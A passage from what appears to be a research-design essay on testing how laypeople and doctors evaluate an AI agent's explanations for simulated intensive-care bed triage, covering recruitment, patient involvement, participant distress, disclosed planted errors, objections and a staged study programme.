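Recruiting 495 intensive care doctors for a two-hour simulation is probably unrealistic. Laypeople are easier to recruit, and testing them can show whether an explanation is understandable and persuasive and which errors it reveals. But it can't show how much an explanation adds to what professionals already know. Doctors may learn little from a consequence explanation, just as firefighters already know that a roof can collapse, but they might be much better than laypeople at spotting a false forecast.

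A layperson's failure to catch a medical error is also hard to interpret, since it may just reflect a lack of training. Researchers should therefore show lay participants factual errors that anyone can check against the record, such as a wrong age. They can reserve mistaken forecasts for experts.

Patients and relatives should help design the study as well as sit on the panel. They may object to a factor that doctors take for granted, or notice that all the cases ignore people with disabilities. They could also rate the accounts participants give to the family of the patient who lost the bed. Researchers should report ratings from patients and relatives separately from the clinicians' ratings, because an average could hide that patients reject a reason most doctors accept.

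### The ethics of causing distress

People may feel moral distress when they can't do what they think is right. A realistic shortage of beds is likely to cause such distress, and a study without any discomfort would have lost part of what it set out to examine. Several participants told Van den Bosch and colleagues that some of their triage decisions felt oppressive, although they knew the patients were fictitious. The researchers debriefed everyone extensively afterwards.

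Researchers can limit the harm without making the decisions trivial. The cases don't need photographs of dying patients or messages that blame the participant. Participants should know beforehand that they will have to deny care to simulated patients, and they should be able to stop at any point and still get paid. Someone should be available to talk to them afterwards. The researchers should stop the study if distress ratings exceed a limit set in advance.

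It is harder to decide whether to exclude people who have made such decisions in real life or lost a relative because no bed was available. They may be at greater risk, but excluding them would remove some of the best-informed participants. Letting them decide whether to take part after seeing a sample case seems better than excluding them all.

Planted errors don't require much deception. Researchers can truthfully tell participants that the agent makes mistakes and that some explanations may be unhelpful, without saying which ones. Afterwards, they should disclose every planted error so that nobody leaves believing that a hospital endorses the agent's priorities.

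### Two objections

No simulation carries real moral weight, so the rates from a simulation shouldn't be used to forecast rates in a hospital. But as with written cases, comparing explanation types only requires assuming that the type that does better in the study also does better in practice.

Researchers can partly test this assumption by raising the stakes. For half the participants, each choice could direct a small real donation to one of two medical charities, and some could learn in advance that they must defend their decisions to a panel of patients. If the explanation types rank the same with and without these stakes, the ranking is less likely to depend on people treating the task as a game. A different ranking would be a serious warning against applying the results to hospitals. A small donation still matters far less than a patient's death, so this test can only weaken the objection.

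The other objection is that results from triage won't transfer to firefighting or targeting. A general ranking of explanation types may well fail to transfer, because the available time, the number of options and people's knowledge all differ. Narrower findings are more likely to transfer. For instance, if people doing triage catch errors only when an explanation mentions the detail that is wrong, there is little reason to expect firefighters to differ. Researchers could record that prediction before testing it in a simulated building fire. One success would be encouraging, but two domains are too few to show how much results vary across domains, just as two cases would be too few to represent triage.

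### Requirements that conflict, and a staged programme

No single experiment can meet all these requirements, because some of them conflict:

- **Developing situations and matched cases.** If a participant's choices determine which beds fill up, participants will soon face different cases. In the example experiment, patients recover or die according to the participant's choices, but the next case always comes from a fixed list. That makes comparison possible at the cost of some realism.
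- **Rare errors and enough data.** An agent that is wrong a quarter of the time gives researchers more errors to analyse, but may keep participants unusually alert. With a more reliable agent, people might check less, and researchers would need many more participants.
- **Verifiable explanations and current agents.** A simple scoring rule makes it possible to hold accuracy constant. An agent built on a language model would be more realistic, but researchers couldn't be sure that its explanations were equally faithful.

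A staged programme could deal with these one at a time:

1. **Build the cases.** The panel judges them, researchers check every explanation against the agent's calculation, and a small pilot tests the wording and measures distress.
2. **Compare all five groups with laypeople.** About 500 participants would be enough for differences of 0.5 standard deviations. If the uninformative text does as well as every real explanation, researchers should redesign the explanations before asking experts for their time.
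3. **Test the best candidates with experts.** Two explanation types and the uninformative text, with 64 people each, would take 192 experts. That is enough for one planned comparison at a difference of 0.5. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 clinicians for an online study, so the number is feasible if the simulation can run remotely.
4. **Change one condition at a time.** Researchers could use an agent that makes fewer errors, let the agent keep routine decisions, replace the scoring rule with a language model or move to firefighting.
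5. **Move towards live decisions.** At first, doctors would decide real cases without the agent and see its recommendation and explanation only afterwards, when neither could affect the patient. If they could then identify the agent's mistakes reliably, a hospital might consider a randomised trial like the one in Colorado child protection, with an independent board able to stop it.
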